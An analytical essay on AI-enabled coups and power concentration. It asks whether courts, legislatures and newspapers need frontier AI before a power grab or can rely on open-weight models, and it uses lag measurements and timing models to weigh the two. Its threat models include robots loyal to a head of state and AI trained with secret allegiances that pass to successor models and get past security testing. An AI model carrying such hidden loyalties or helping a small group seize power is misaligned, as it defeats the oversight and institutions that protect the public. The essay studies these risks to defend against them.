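# Giving checking institutions capable AI before a power grab, or relying on open models that arrive later

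## The threat and the two proposed safeguards

In an AI-enabled power grab, one person or a small group relies on advanced artificial intelligence to seize power or entrench it illegitimately, for example through a coup. Checking institutions, including legislatures, courts, auditors, newspapers, opposition parties, company boards and allied governments, can detect, resist or reverse such an attempt. If those grabbing power have far better AI than everyone trying to stop them, checking institutions may need capable AI of their own, but people disagree about when these institutions should get it.

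One proposal is to give checking institutions capable AI before a power grab, either by publishing models close to the best in existence or by guaranteeing chosen institutions access to them. The other is to rely on freely downloadable models, which trail the best models by some months. The argument for waiting is that these models will arrive soon enough, and that earlier release would give dangerous tools to criminals and hostile states. Few people have addressed the whole question in one place. Researchers on concentration of power tend to recommend sharing AI without working out the timing, and researchers on open models tend to write about misuse, so the case for either proposal has to be partly inferred from two separate literatures.

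### Models, weights and access

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, released or not. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with a boundary that moves as the technology and its conditions of use change, so no fixed size or training budget identifies a frontier model. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and modify its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such releases irreversible because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

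The alternative is hosted access, in which the model stays on the computers of its developer or a cloud company, and users reach it through a web page or an API, an interface that lets their own software send it requests. The developer can monitor usage, limit it, revoke a user's access or withdraw the model, but has none of these controls over a copy that someone has downloaded. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives this as a reason to keep the most capable systems closed. A company can use these controls to cut off a terrorist, but also to cut off a court, newspaper or committee that is investigating it.

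The catch-up lag is the time between a closed frontier model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at only several months, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

### How AI could help a small group take power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the threat at length in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research institute that works on AI strategy. They start from the observation that even dictators need soldiers to fire and civil servants to sign orders, and that a coup fails if enough of them refuse. They argue that AI that surpassed top human experts in the skills needed for seizing power would reduce this dependence on other people. In April 2025, they regarded such AI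 as far beyond the systems of the day. They name three risk factors.

The simplest way to seize power is with an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. In one illustration, a military buys robots to replace soldiers while tension with a rival is rising. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, and in some circumstances the robots will carry out an illegal order. No one has had to hide anything, and the head of state could defend each step as proper.

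AI could also be made secretly loyal. A chief executive who has replaced most of the staff with obedient AI could order it to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models. Those models would pass the allegiance on to their successors, until their descendants were running military equipment that had cleared every security test. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, Davidson thought that compromising 10% of the equipment might be enough, provided the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. But he also thought secret loyalty would be technically harder to achieve than open loyalty, because someone might run a new test on the stored weights years later and expose the scheme.

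The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where only a few people have AI with superhuman skill in strategy, cyber offence and weapons development. They might use it to design and build weapons without any workers who could blow the whistle, or to hack into autonomous systems the military already runs. They might also use it to win elections and find loopholes in a constitution.

All of this is forecasting. In an AXRP interview, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, and called the number "very made up".

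### Why exclusive access carries the argument

The case for equipping checking institutions rests mostly on exclusive access. Forethought argues that if everyone had these capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because different actors could keep each other in check. Exclusive access is the only one of the three risk factors that concerns who has the better AI; giving a parliament an excellent model would not, for example, let it change whom a drone obeys.

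However, closing the gap in AI capability early might also indirectly prevent the other two risks, while people are still testing and buying the systems. Auditors may miss a secret loyalty because their AI is weaker than that of the company they are auditing, and a leader with exclusive access to more capable AI could ask it how best to get loyal systems into the army.

Access could narrow between AI projects or within one. Between projects, Forethought points first to cost, citing an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, which few organisations can pay. A project that automates AI research might then pull away from its rivals, and a government might merge projects for security reasons. The leader could extend its lead by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them. Imogen Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining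 Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, add that someone without a technical lead could create an imbalance overnight by hacking the best system or taking control of it through policy, force or coercion.

The gap can be wider and harder to see within a project. In 2025, many employees of AI companies could use "helpful-only" models, which have few safety restrictions, while the public got more restricted versions some months later. Forethought's researchers expect companies to tighten access as capabilities become more dangerous, while chief executives demand exemptions for themselves and heads of state do the same, citing national security. Automating research would remove the other people who need access for their work. In the extreme case, a handful of executives would direct a vast AI workforce and no one outside would know how capable it was, since the researchers found no requirement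 in April 2025 for companies to disclose what their internally deployed models could do.

Published comparisons of open and closed models cover only the closed models that outsiders can test. They leave out a model that five people use in secret, and open models could take much longer than several months to catch up with it.

Organisations with identical model weights can still differ in capability, because one may be able to run a million copies while another can run only ten. Stead and Hobbs list hardware as a separate source of asymmetry, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

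### Sudden coups and gradual entrenchment

Political scientists distinguish military coups from executive ones, and Davidson discussed both on AXRP. For military coups, he relied on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, whose thesis is that a coup succeeds by making soldiers expect it to succeed. Nobody wants to be on the losing side, so the plotters capture the radio station and announce a plausible victory, and the lack of resistance persuades other soldiers that the coup has won. A minority of the army can succeed this way even when most of the army would prefer the old government. An executive coup is slower. An elected leader packs the courts and the legislature with loyalists and removes constraints one by one, as in Venezuela, and it may be hard to say exactly when democracy ended.

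Hadshar has since put more weight on an even slower process. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, she described a United States in which nobody ever cancels an election. Technology companies run biased AI systems that help the parties choose candidates acceptable to those companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so the candidates compete to offer the best state handouts, and people go along with it because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. In her account, active power grabs, the concentration of wealth, and the erosion of people's ability to understand what is happening reinforce one another. Davidson differs from her only in emphasis. He also takes wealth and public understanding seriously but gives them less weight.

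Sudden coups and gradual entrenchment pose different problems for a safeguard that depends on timing. A sudden coup might be over before any new model arrives. Gradual entrenchment could leave years for open models to improve, but there may never be a moment when a court or a newspaper knows that it should be using one. A fictional scenario in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* runs from 2029 to 2035, a long time in AI development, and the public has AI advisers throughout. But these advisers are weaker versions of the leading companies' own models, and they argue persuasively for a merger those companies want. Less advanced models also cannot detect the bias in the government's systems.

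Whether a delay is too long depends on when a power grab becomes irreversible. Stead and Hobbs count a concentration of power as extreme only if it is structurally entrenched, so that no one can meaningfully contest it. When Qureshi asked in an interview why an AI-backed regime should last when others fell, Hadshar answered that rivals played a large part in those falls, since other powers conquered Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union lost a visible competition. A regime with no rivals left would face neither conquest nor competition.

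### Two claims that could be false

Prepositioning means giving checking institutions capable AI, and the means to use it, before a power grab begins. The term also refers to the claim that institutions without such AI beforehand will be unable to get it or use it in time to matter. The rival claim, later diffusion, is that open-weight models will reach similar capability soon enough for these institutions to act.

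Three intervals decide between the two. One is the catch-up lag, L. Another is setup time, S, which an institution needs to turn an available model into working capacity by finding hardware, staff, data and legal permission. The third is consolidation time, C, which runs from the day the leader first has the enabling capability to the day the power grab can no longer be reversed. Later diffusion can work only if

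L + S < C.

Both L and C start when the leader gains the capability, not when the public hears about it. Forethought noted that companies were already using models internally for months before releasing them, and those months count against the institutions. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the leader will have advanced further by the time an open model reaches the leader's earlier level.

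Either claim could fail. Prepositioning is unnecessary if L and S are reliably short compared with C, and useless if better AI would not help the institutions. Later diffusion fails if consolidation is quick or if developers stop releasing open models, which a leader with influence over regulation might bring about. There are plausible reasons to hope that consolidation would be slow. 80,000 Hours suggests that self-improving AI might speed up progress only briefly, which would allow laggards to catch up, and people who hold power now will fight hard to keep it.

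Prepositioning can itself mean three different things, and arguments against one of them often leave the others standing.

One way to give checking institutions capable AI is to release near-frontier weights publicly. This reaches every such institution at once, including any that a list of recipients would have missed, and no company can later cut off access. It also gives everyone else the same access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* credits open-weight models with distributing power and removing single points of failure, but also warns of their greater potential for misuse.

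Giving checking institutions capable AI early can mean reserved access, in which named institutions can use a frontier model that the public cannot. This is closest to what researchers on power concentration recommend. 80,000 Hours would share the best capabilities widely where that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted actors such as Congress and auditors. Forethought recommends something similar, with the recipients depending on the capability. Hosted access limits misuse, but it also lets the host cut the institutions off. Somebody also has to choose the institutions, and strengthening one check can weaken another. Hadshar gave Qureshi the example of government oversight of AI companies, which makes a company coup less likely but makes it easier for officials to abuse their power.

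It can also mean readiness, which involves no early release. An institution buys or reserves computing power, trains staff, settles the legal questions and practises on whatever open model exists, so that it can switch to a better one the week it appears. In terms of the intervals, readiness uses up S in advance and leaves L unchanged. The hardware requirements show why it is needed. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, said of an earlier generation of open models that many actors may lack the computing power to use them rigorously and at scale. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that serving the largest current ones takes substantial computing power and expertise. The *Framework* uses this to explain why criminal misuse of the biggest models is concentrated among the well-resourced, but it applies equally to a provincial newspaper or an appeals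 court.

Someone who opposes early release of weights can therefore still favour readiness, and arguably has to, since later diffusion depends on it.

### Soldiers, law and money

Both safeguards depend on the assumption that the quality of each side's AI has a large effect on who wins, which may be wrong. 80,000 Hours concedes that "just having really good AI doesn't automatically put you in charge of key institutions". When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked whether a head of state could stage a coup with exclusive access alone, Davidson answered that it was "a lot less clear" than with loyal AI deployed through the army and government. He thought the obvious use of exclusive access would be to get advice on how to deploy loyal systems, and that a coup without them would require something closer to science fiction, such as automated factories that quickly produce overwhelming weapons.

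The loyal-army route, by contrast, may need no special AI advice, because the strategy of making the robots obey the president is already obvious. Filan wondered whether opponents could respond by substituting their own AI. Davidson doubted it, because the government controls the hardware of its military robots, so no one else can install software on them. An outside model can analyse and recommend, but it has no formal authority to act within the political system. Even if a supreme court used the best legal AI to write a flawless ruling, the robots could still obey the president instead.

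In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar worries that a government which draws nearly all its revenue from AI companies loses its economic reason to care what citizens want, much as some oil states have. She put oil at roughly 30% of revenue in democratic Norway and 70% in the Gulf states. Giving journalists better models would help citizens understand that change, but it would not restore the leverage they had as workers and taxpayers.

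These objections are strongest once loyal machines are in place or the tax base has shifted. Before then, the legislature still votes on the procurement contract, auditors can test the software, and officers and officials are still people whose expectations can change. If capable AI helps checking institutions at all, it probably helps them in this earlier period, which is a reason to give it to them early. A good part of the contest would therefore take place before anyone could be certain that a power grab had begun.

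## How far open models trail the frontier

If checking institutions rely on open models, how long they wait for capable AI depends on how far those models trail the frontier. Several groups measured this lag in 2026. Their results range from little more than a month to ten months, mostly because the groups used different tests and definitions of catching up.

### Computing the lag

The usual method takes the best open model's score on some test and finds the date when a closed model first scored as high. The lag is the time since that date. If O(t) is the best open score on day t and F(s) is the best closed score on day s, then

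lag(t) = t − (the earliest s for which F(s) ≥ O(t)).

Raschka (2026) worked through a recent case in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. On 4 November 2026 Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models released at different times. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. It will keep growing by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model.

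The gap can also be measured in points on a single day, which, unlike the lag, shows how much better the leader's AI is now. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. In June 2026, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), the best open model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, which scored 60, and the lag would still have been 3.4 months if it had scored 90.

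These figures measure how long ago closed models were as good as the best open model is today. The L in the condition L + S < C is instead the time from when the leader reaches a new capability to when open models match it. The two lags are equal if open and closed models improve at the same steady pace, but otherwise they can differ a lot.

### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has repeatedly estimated the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts many benchmarks on one scale. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50% on it, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch then finds the capability that best explains each model's scores, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

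In October 2025, Epoch AI compared the best open and closed models' scores since January 2023 and measured how far behind the open models were in time. The average lag was 3.5 months, which Epoch reported as about three, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average difference in score was 7 points. Meta's open Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

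In May 2026, Epoch AI measured the lag differently. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, because the method changed and four months is well inside the earlier confidence interval.

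Both estimates are generous to open models. In the May analysis, Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months. The six-month figure is more relevant to an institution that needs AI as good as the leader's.

Open models can be further behind in particular skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of the index restricted to cyber capability. It found that the top open model in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

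In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its own cyber tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put the lag at 4 to 7 months. On 70 short tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and reverse-engineering software, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. On this task, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The longer lag on the longer task is worrying for anyone who wants to leave an open model working on its own, but AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests.

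The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured in cyber capability for open models released between January and September 2025. But AISI warned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyber tasks when it was released, but well short of the strongest closed American models.

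### Public and private tests

A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the lag depends heavily on whether developers can see the questions. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind closed models on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. The comparison set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model crossing each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

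The most likely explanation is that developers of open models tune them more closely to public tests. Public test questions can leak into training data, or developers can build practice tasks that closely resemble them. Scores then rise more than general ability does. Developers of closed models can do the same, but Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open developers do it more aggressively, and warns that its estimates may therefore understate the gap.

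Some biases could make the lag on private tests look longer than it is. Private testers often run open models through third-party hosts to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had some access to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that the comparison counted as private. The true lag on unseen problems may therefore be somewhat less than 8 to 10 months. Still, a court examining a new emergency decree, or an auditor reviewing a company's internal records, gives the model a problem it wasn't trained on, so the private figure is probably the better guide for checking institutions.

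Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) took a different approach, based on how long a task a model can complete, where length is the time a human would need. Mozilla used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on such tasks. It found that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could, and that the length closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months. The lag is then the time closed models need to improve by a factor of 1.74:

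5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months.

A single index can give a badly misleading picture of the trend. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) fitted a straight line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not believe this result and repeated the analysis with 18 benchmarks. The average lag across them was just under five months and barely changed over time. As of 3 December, Raschka's figure for the best open model's lag was 93 days.

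### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights at the end of the month. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was one of the largest open-weight models yet. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three closed models were less than two months old.

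*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) makes a good case that open models were further behind than these results suggest. Of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or the ability to act as an agent. None tested cyber, biology, chemistry or the use of very long documents, and few involved serious mathematics. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives 58% of its weight to agentic work and short coding problems, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. On FrontierMath it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

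Other assessments fall between these. Raschka's index gives a lag of 95 days from the day the weights became public. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, Kimi K3 cut the gap from a debated 6 to 9 months to perhaps 3 to 5. But *On Kimi K3* pointed out that the model's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, and Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* noted that Moonshot itself did not claim to have reached the frontier. Kimi K3 seems to have been a very good model, but roughly as good as the trend predicted.

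The forward-looking lag can be much longer than the backward-looking one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimated an ECI score of 161 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April 2026, and 155.5 for Kimi K3. On the overall trend for Chinese models, one would reach 161 around 7 March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic's announcement. On the separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai, that would happen in late December 2026, nearly nine months after the announcement. The lag measured backward from Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months.

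Events may have moved faster than that forecast. Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index by 4 November. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.1 an ECI score of 166. If the two models also match on ECI, an open model overtook Mythos Preview within seven months. That match is very uncertain, because Kimi K3 looked much closer to the frontier on an Artificial Analysis index than on ECI, and the same may be true of its successor.

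### Models that outsiders cannot test

These measurements all exclude the time a developer has a model to itself before release, which can be long. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that OpenAI had GPT-4 for 218 days between finishing its training and releasing it.

Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of how much this adds. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of it from 24 February 2026, though not necessarily the version announced in April. Mythos Preview has about the same estimated ECI score as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June. Kimi K3.1 Pro surpassed Fable 5 on Raschka's index when its weights came out on 4 November. Open models therefore took at most 148 days (about five months) to catch up, counting from Fable 5's public release, or at most 253 days (about eight months), counting from Anthropic's first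 internal use of a similar model. The longer figure is closer to L.

### Running a published model

Even after a model's weights are public, an institution needs the hardware to run it. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 35 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces this to 18 chips, not counting the extra memory needed to run the model. A national audit office could buy such a system, but a local newspaper probably could not.

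Renting is much easier. AISI estimated that a long cyber test, in which a model processed 100 million tokens (fragments of text), cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 at advertised prices and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. The price should not deter many institutions. However, a host can cut off a customer who rents an open model, just as a closed model's provider can. Unlike with a closed model, the customer can then take the same weights to another host, unless the government or company under investigation can pressure all of them.

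An institution that wants to run a model on its own ordinary computers has to wait longer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's earlier performance within a year. A journalist who can't risk sending a source's documents to an outside company may therefore face a lag closer to a year than to four months.

### Why the lag could grow

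Most of the leading open models come from a few Chinese companies. On 3 December 2026, the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's index, compared with 93 days for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Without the Chinese models, the lag on that index would have been almost twice as long.

These companies have far fewer chips than their American competitors. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese developers have partly made up for this with smuggled chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth reached China through Malaysia. They have also rented computing power from data centres abroad, which let them use Nvidia's chips without importing them.

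A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced AI chips. It requires a licence for such chips if they are in data centres that supply significant computing power to those companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). The lag grows every day that no better open model appears, so longer intervals between releases mean longer lags. If Kimi K3.1 Pro were still the best open model a year after its release, the lag would be 429 days. Another company might well release a better one sooner, but other Chinese developers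 face the same rule.

Chinese developers also benefit from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A stronger model can also grade a weaker one's answers during training, which works in a similar way. Anthropic has several times traced large-scale distillation of its models to Chinese laboratories, but nobody outside those laboratories knows how much of their progress depends on it. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so it would help open models least when a developer keeps its best model secret, and that exclusive access makes a power grab more likely.

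Companies can also decide not to publish a model's weights. Meta once had an open model level with the frontier, but Epoch AI lists its Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an API. Alibaba, a Chinese developer known for open models, did the same with Qwen3-Max. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety reasons. In *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI said that, as far as they knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. Delays like this may become more common as open models gain more dangerous skills. Companies may also become less open as they catch up, because they have less need to give their models away to attract customers.

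Governments could make the decision for them. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that the Chinese government was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open weights, while the US government seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on its trade blacklist. By September, according to Mozilla, the US government had considered and rejected a ban on open models, and a major American laboratory had resumed publishing weights. Open models remained available that summer, but their supply depended on both governments' decisions.

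Evidence also suggests that open models are catching up faster. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, each beginning when a closed model introduced a new kind of capability, and find that the time open models needed to match that first model roughly halved from one era to the next. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which introduced reasoning models in September 2024. Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to overtake Claude Opus 4.5, which made AI agents reliable in November 2025. Competitors are getting better at working out what the leader did, copying it and improving on it.

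But three eras are a short trend, and over that period the gap was widest just after a breakthrough. The capabilities that would make a power grab possible, such as fully automated AI research, would probably arrive as a breakthrough. If so, an average taken over quieter months would understate how long checking institutions would have to wait.

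## When a later model arrives too late

Whether four or seven months is too long to wait for an open model depends on how quickly a power grab becomes irreversible. Nobody has measured this for an AI-enabled power grab, because none has happened, and nobody has measured how long a court or newspaper takes to start using a new model. Any calculation therefore has to use illustrative numbers, but it still shows which safeguard fails first as time runs short.

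### Starting the clock

Suppose on day 0 a leading developer's best model becomes good enough to make a power grab possible. The public may not hear about it for months, because developers use new models internally before releasing them.

An institution that starts preparing only when a matching open model appears is ready after the catch-up lag L plus the setup time S, which must total less than the consolidation time C.

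But an institution can prepare while it waits. If it starts p months before day 0, it is ready at

max(L, S − p)

months, because it needs both the model and the preparation. With a lag of 4 months and a setup time of 6, it only has to start two months before day 0 to be ready when the open model arrives. The difficulty is that it won't know when day 0 is. Suppose a legislature becomes suspicious three months after day 0 and starts preparing then. It is ready in month 9, five months after a suitable open model came out.

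Staff can practise on an older model and lawyers can settle the rules in advance, but no one can install and test the new model until it arrives. Leaving out that step simplifies the calculation and slightly overstates how well institutions that prepare early would do.

### Deadlines of 3, 8 and 24 months

With a setup time of 6 months, an institution is ready at these times:

| What the institution does | Ready if the lag is 4 months | Ready if the lag is 7 months |
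|---|---|---|
| Waits for an open model, then prepares | Month 10 | Month 13 |
| Prepares in advance, then uses an open model | Month 4 | Month 7 |
| Gets the frontier model on day 0, then prepares | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| Prepares in advance and gets the frontier model on day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 |

If consolidation takes 24 months, every approach works. Even with the longer lag, an institution that does nothing until an open model appears has 11 months left. Early access would still give it more time to act, but it would be hard to justify accepting much more misuse to gain that time.

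If consolidation takes 8 months, open models are enough only for institutions that have already prepared. If open models arrive 4 months after the frontier model, an institution that waits for one before preparing is two months too late, while one that prepared in advance has four months to spare. Preparation helps more than early access in this case, because it saves six months rather than four. With a 7-month lag, early access helps more. The prepared institution has only one month left, which is hardly enough for a court to hear a case, while an unprepared one with the frontier model has two.

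If consolidation takes three months, the open model arrives too late at either lag, however well the institution has prepared. Only early access to the frontier model helps, and even that fails if the institution still needs six months to start using it. Forethought argues that safeguards must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully assist with a coup, which seems right for a deadline this short.

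Waiting is safe if C is longer than L + S. If C is between L and L + S, the outcome depends on whether the institution has prepared, and if C is shorter than L, open models arrive too late. Lengthening the lag from 4 to 7 months therefore matters most for power grabs that take between 4 and 7 months. Open models could help a prepared institution stop these if the lag is 4 months, but would arrive too late if it is 7.

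Meeting the deadline is also no guarantee of success. An institution still needs time to investigate and act once it has the model.

### How quickly a shared model ages

Suppose the leading developer gives a court its best model once and never updates it. If open models trail the leader by a fixed number of months, they match the court's model after that many months, and anyone can then download something better. A single grant therefore keeps the court ahead of open models for only four months with the shorter lag, or seven with the longer one.

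To see this in symbols, let F(t) be the leader's capability at time t. Open models then have capability F(t − L), and a model that the developer handed over at time g has capability F(g). If F is always rising, the court's model is better only while

t − g < L,

that is, while the model is younger than the lag.

This is a problem for prepositioning because nobody knows when a power grab will begin. If a parliament receives a frontier model a year before one begins, that model will be 12 months behind the leader when the parliament needs it, and open models are only four or seven months behind. The parliament will also have gained experience, contracts and trained staff, which become outdated much more slowly, but it could have gained most of those with an open model.

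To keep the institution's model ahead of open ones, the developer has to grant it a newer model at least once every L months, or three times a year if the lag is 4 months. If the developer did this only once a year, the institution would do better with an open model for eight months out of twelve.

Publishing weights has the same limitation. A frontier model has no lag on the day a company publishes its weights, but it then falls behind newer models like any other open model.

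All this assumes that open developers keep publishing. If new chip controls or a change of policy stopped them, a model a court already had could stay ahead of anything public for years. An old grant therefore insures against an end to new open models, even though it is a poor way to keep up with the leader.

Repeated grants also depend on the developer's cooperation, and a developer planning a power grab has a strong reason to stop making them. If it stops on day 0 and the last grant was two months earlier, the institution keeps its advantage over open models for only another two months at the shorter lag. An institution would therefore want to secure a right to future models while it still has the influence to insist on one. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Davidson for 80,000 Hours, suggested that groups with real power today could demand parity early and might win the argument, and Davidson agreed.

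### How long coups and backsliding take

Scholars treat coups as quick almost by definition. Powell and Thyne, who maintain a worldwide dataset of coups, count one as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues (2022) list many definitions of a coup in *Forum*, including one that covers only attempts to take power in less than seven days. These rules classify events and do not measure how long a typical coup lasts. But if the decisive struggle is over within a week, an open model due in four months cannot affect it, and neither can a frontier model that nobody has installed.

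The decisive part can be much shorter than a week. Singh's *Seizing Power* covers 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. Singh argues that soldiers join whichever side they expect to win, and those expectations can change very quickly. On AXRP, Davidson described a common tactic from the book, in which the plotters call the top commanders to a meeting and announce that everyone present has agreed to a coup. When nobody objects, the balance may shift in that one meeting.

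Counterweights to the army work only if they exist before a coup begins. Some rulers keep presidential guards or militarised police outside the military's command, a practice that political scientists call counterbalancing. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) uses data on security forces from many countries and 16 case studies to show that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed. It does so mainly by giving some soldiers an incentive to resist, rather than by making it harder for the plotters to coordinate. A ruler can't raise a presidential guard on the morning of a coup, and an institution that needs AI during one must likewise have it already.

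However, De Bruin also found that counterbalancing is risky. According to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), which summarises De Bruin's later book, rival forces can provoke new coup attempts by making the army resentful, and they make an attempt more likely to escalate into civil war. A president might similarly see a court's or legislature's new AI as a threat and act sooner. The comparison is loose because courts, unlike rival forces, are unarmed, but it is a reason not to assume that strengthening a check in advance can only lengthen C.

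People can have months of warning that something is wrong before a coup. Thailand's coup of May 2014 came after months of political violence and turmoil, according to Pew Research Center (2017), though this doesn't show that the army spent those months plotting.

An AI-enabled coup might need far more preparation than that. Davidson told AXRP that he expected hundreds of specialised AI systems to run different pieces of equipment, rather than one general-purpose model controlling every robot and drone. A company that wanted secret control would have to influence the design of all these systems while military contractors reviewed the designs for flaws. He thought this might be impossible. Even if it were possible, it could easily take longer than 24 months, in which case open models would arrive in plenty of time.

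But preparation counts towards C only if it happens after day 0. A head of state may already have robots in service, loyal judges and a compliant legislature when the decisive AI capability arrives. Davidson thought that the leaders of autocratic countries such as China and Russia had in effect completed half or more of the steps towards an executive coup. A power grab that takes ten years in total could then have a consolidation time of a few weeks, if the leader has little left to do on day 0.

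Democratic backsliding is usually slower. When elected leaders carry it out, the political scientist Nancy Bermeo calls it executive aggrandisement. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades before Hugo Chávez became president in 1999. Most observers considered it authoritarian by 2020, so the change took up to two decades, with many reversals. On that timescale, even an institution that takes 13 months to get started has years left.

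A particular institution may have much less time to act than the country as a whole. Suppose a president packs the constitutional court in month 9 but could still lose an election in month 60. With a 4-month lag, a court that waits for an open model and then prepares is ready in month 10. By then its new judges may not want to use the model against the president. Newspapers and opposition parties might have more time, but they would have to work without the court.

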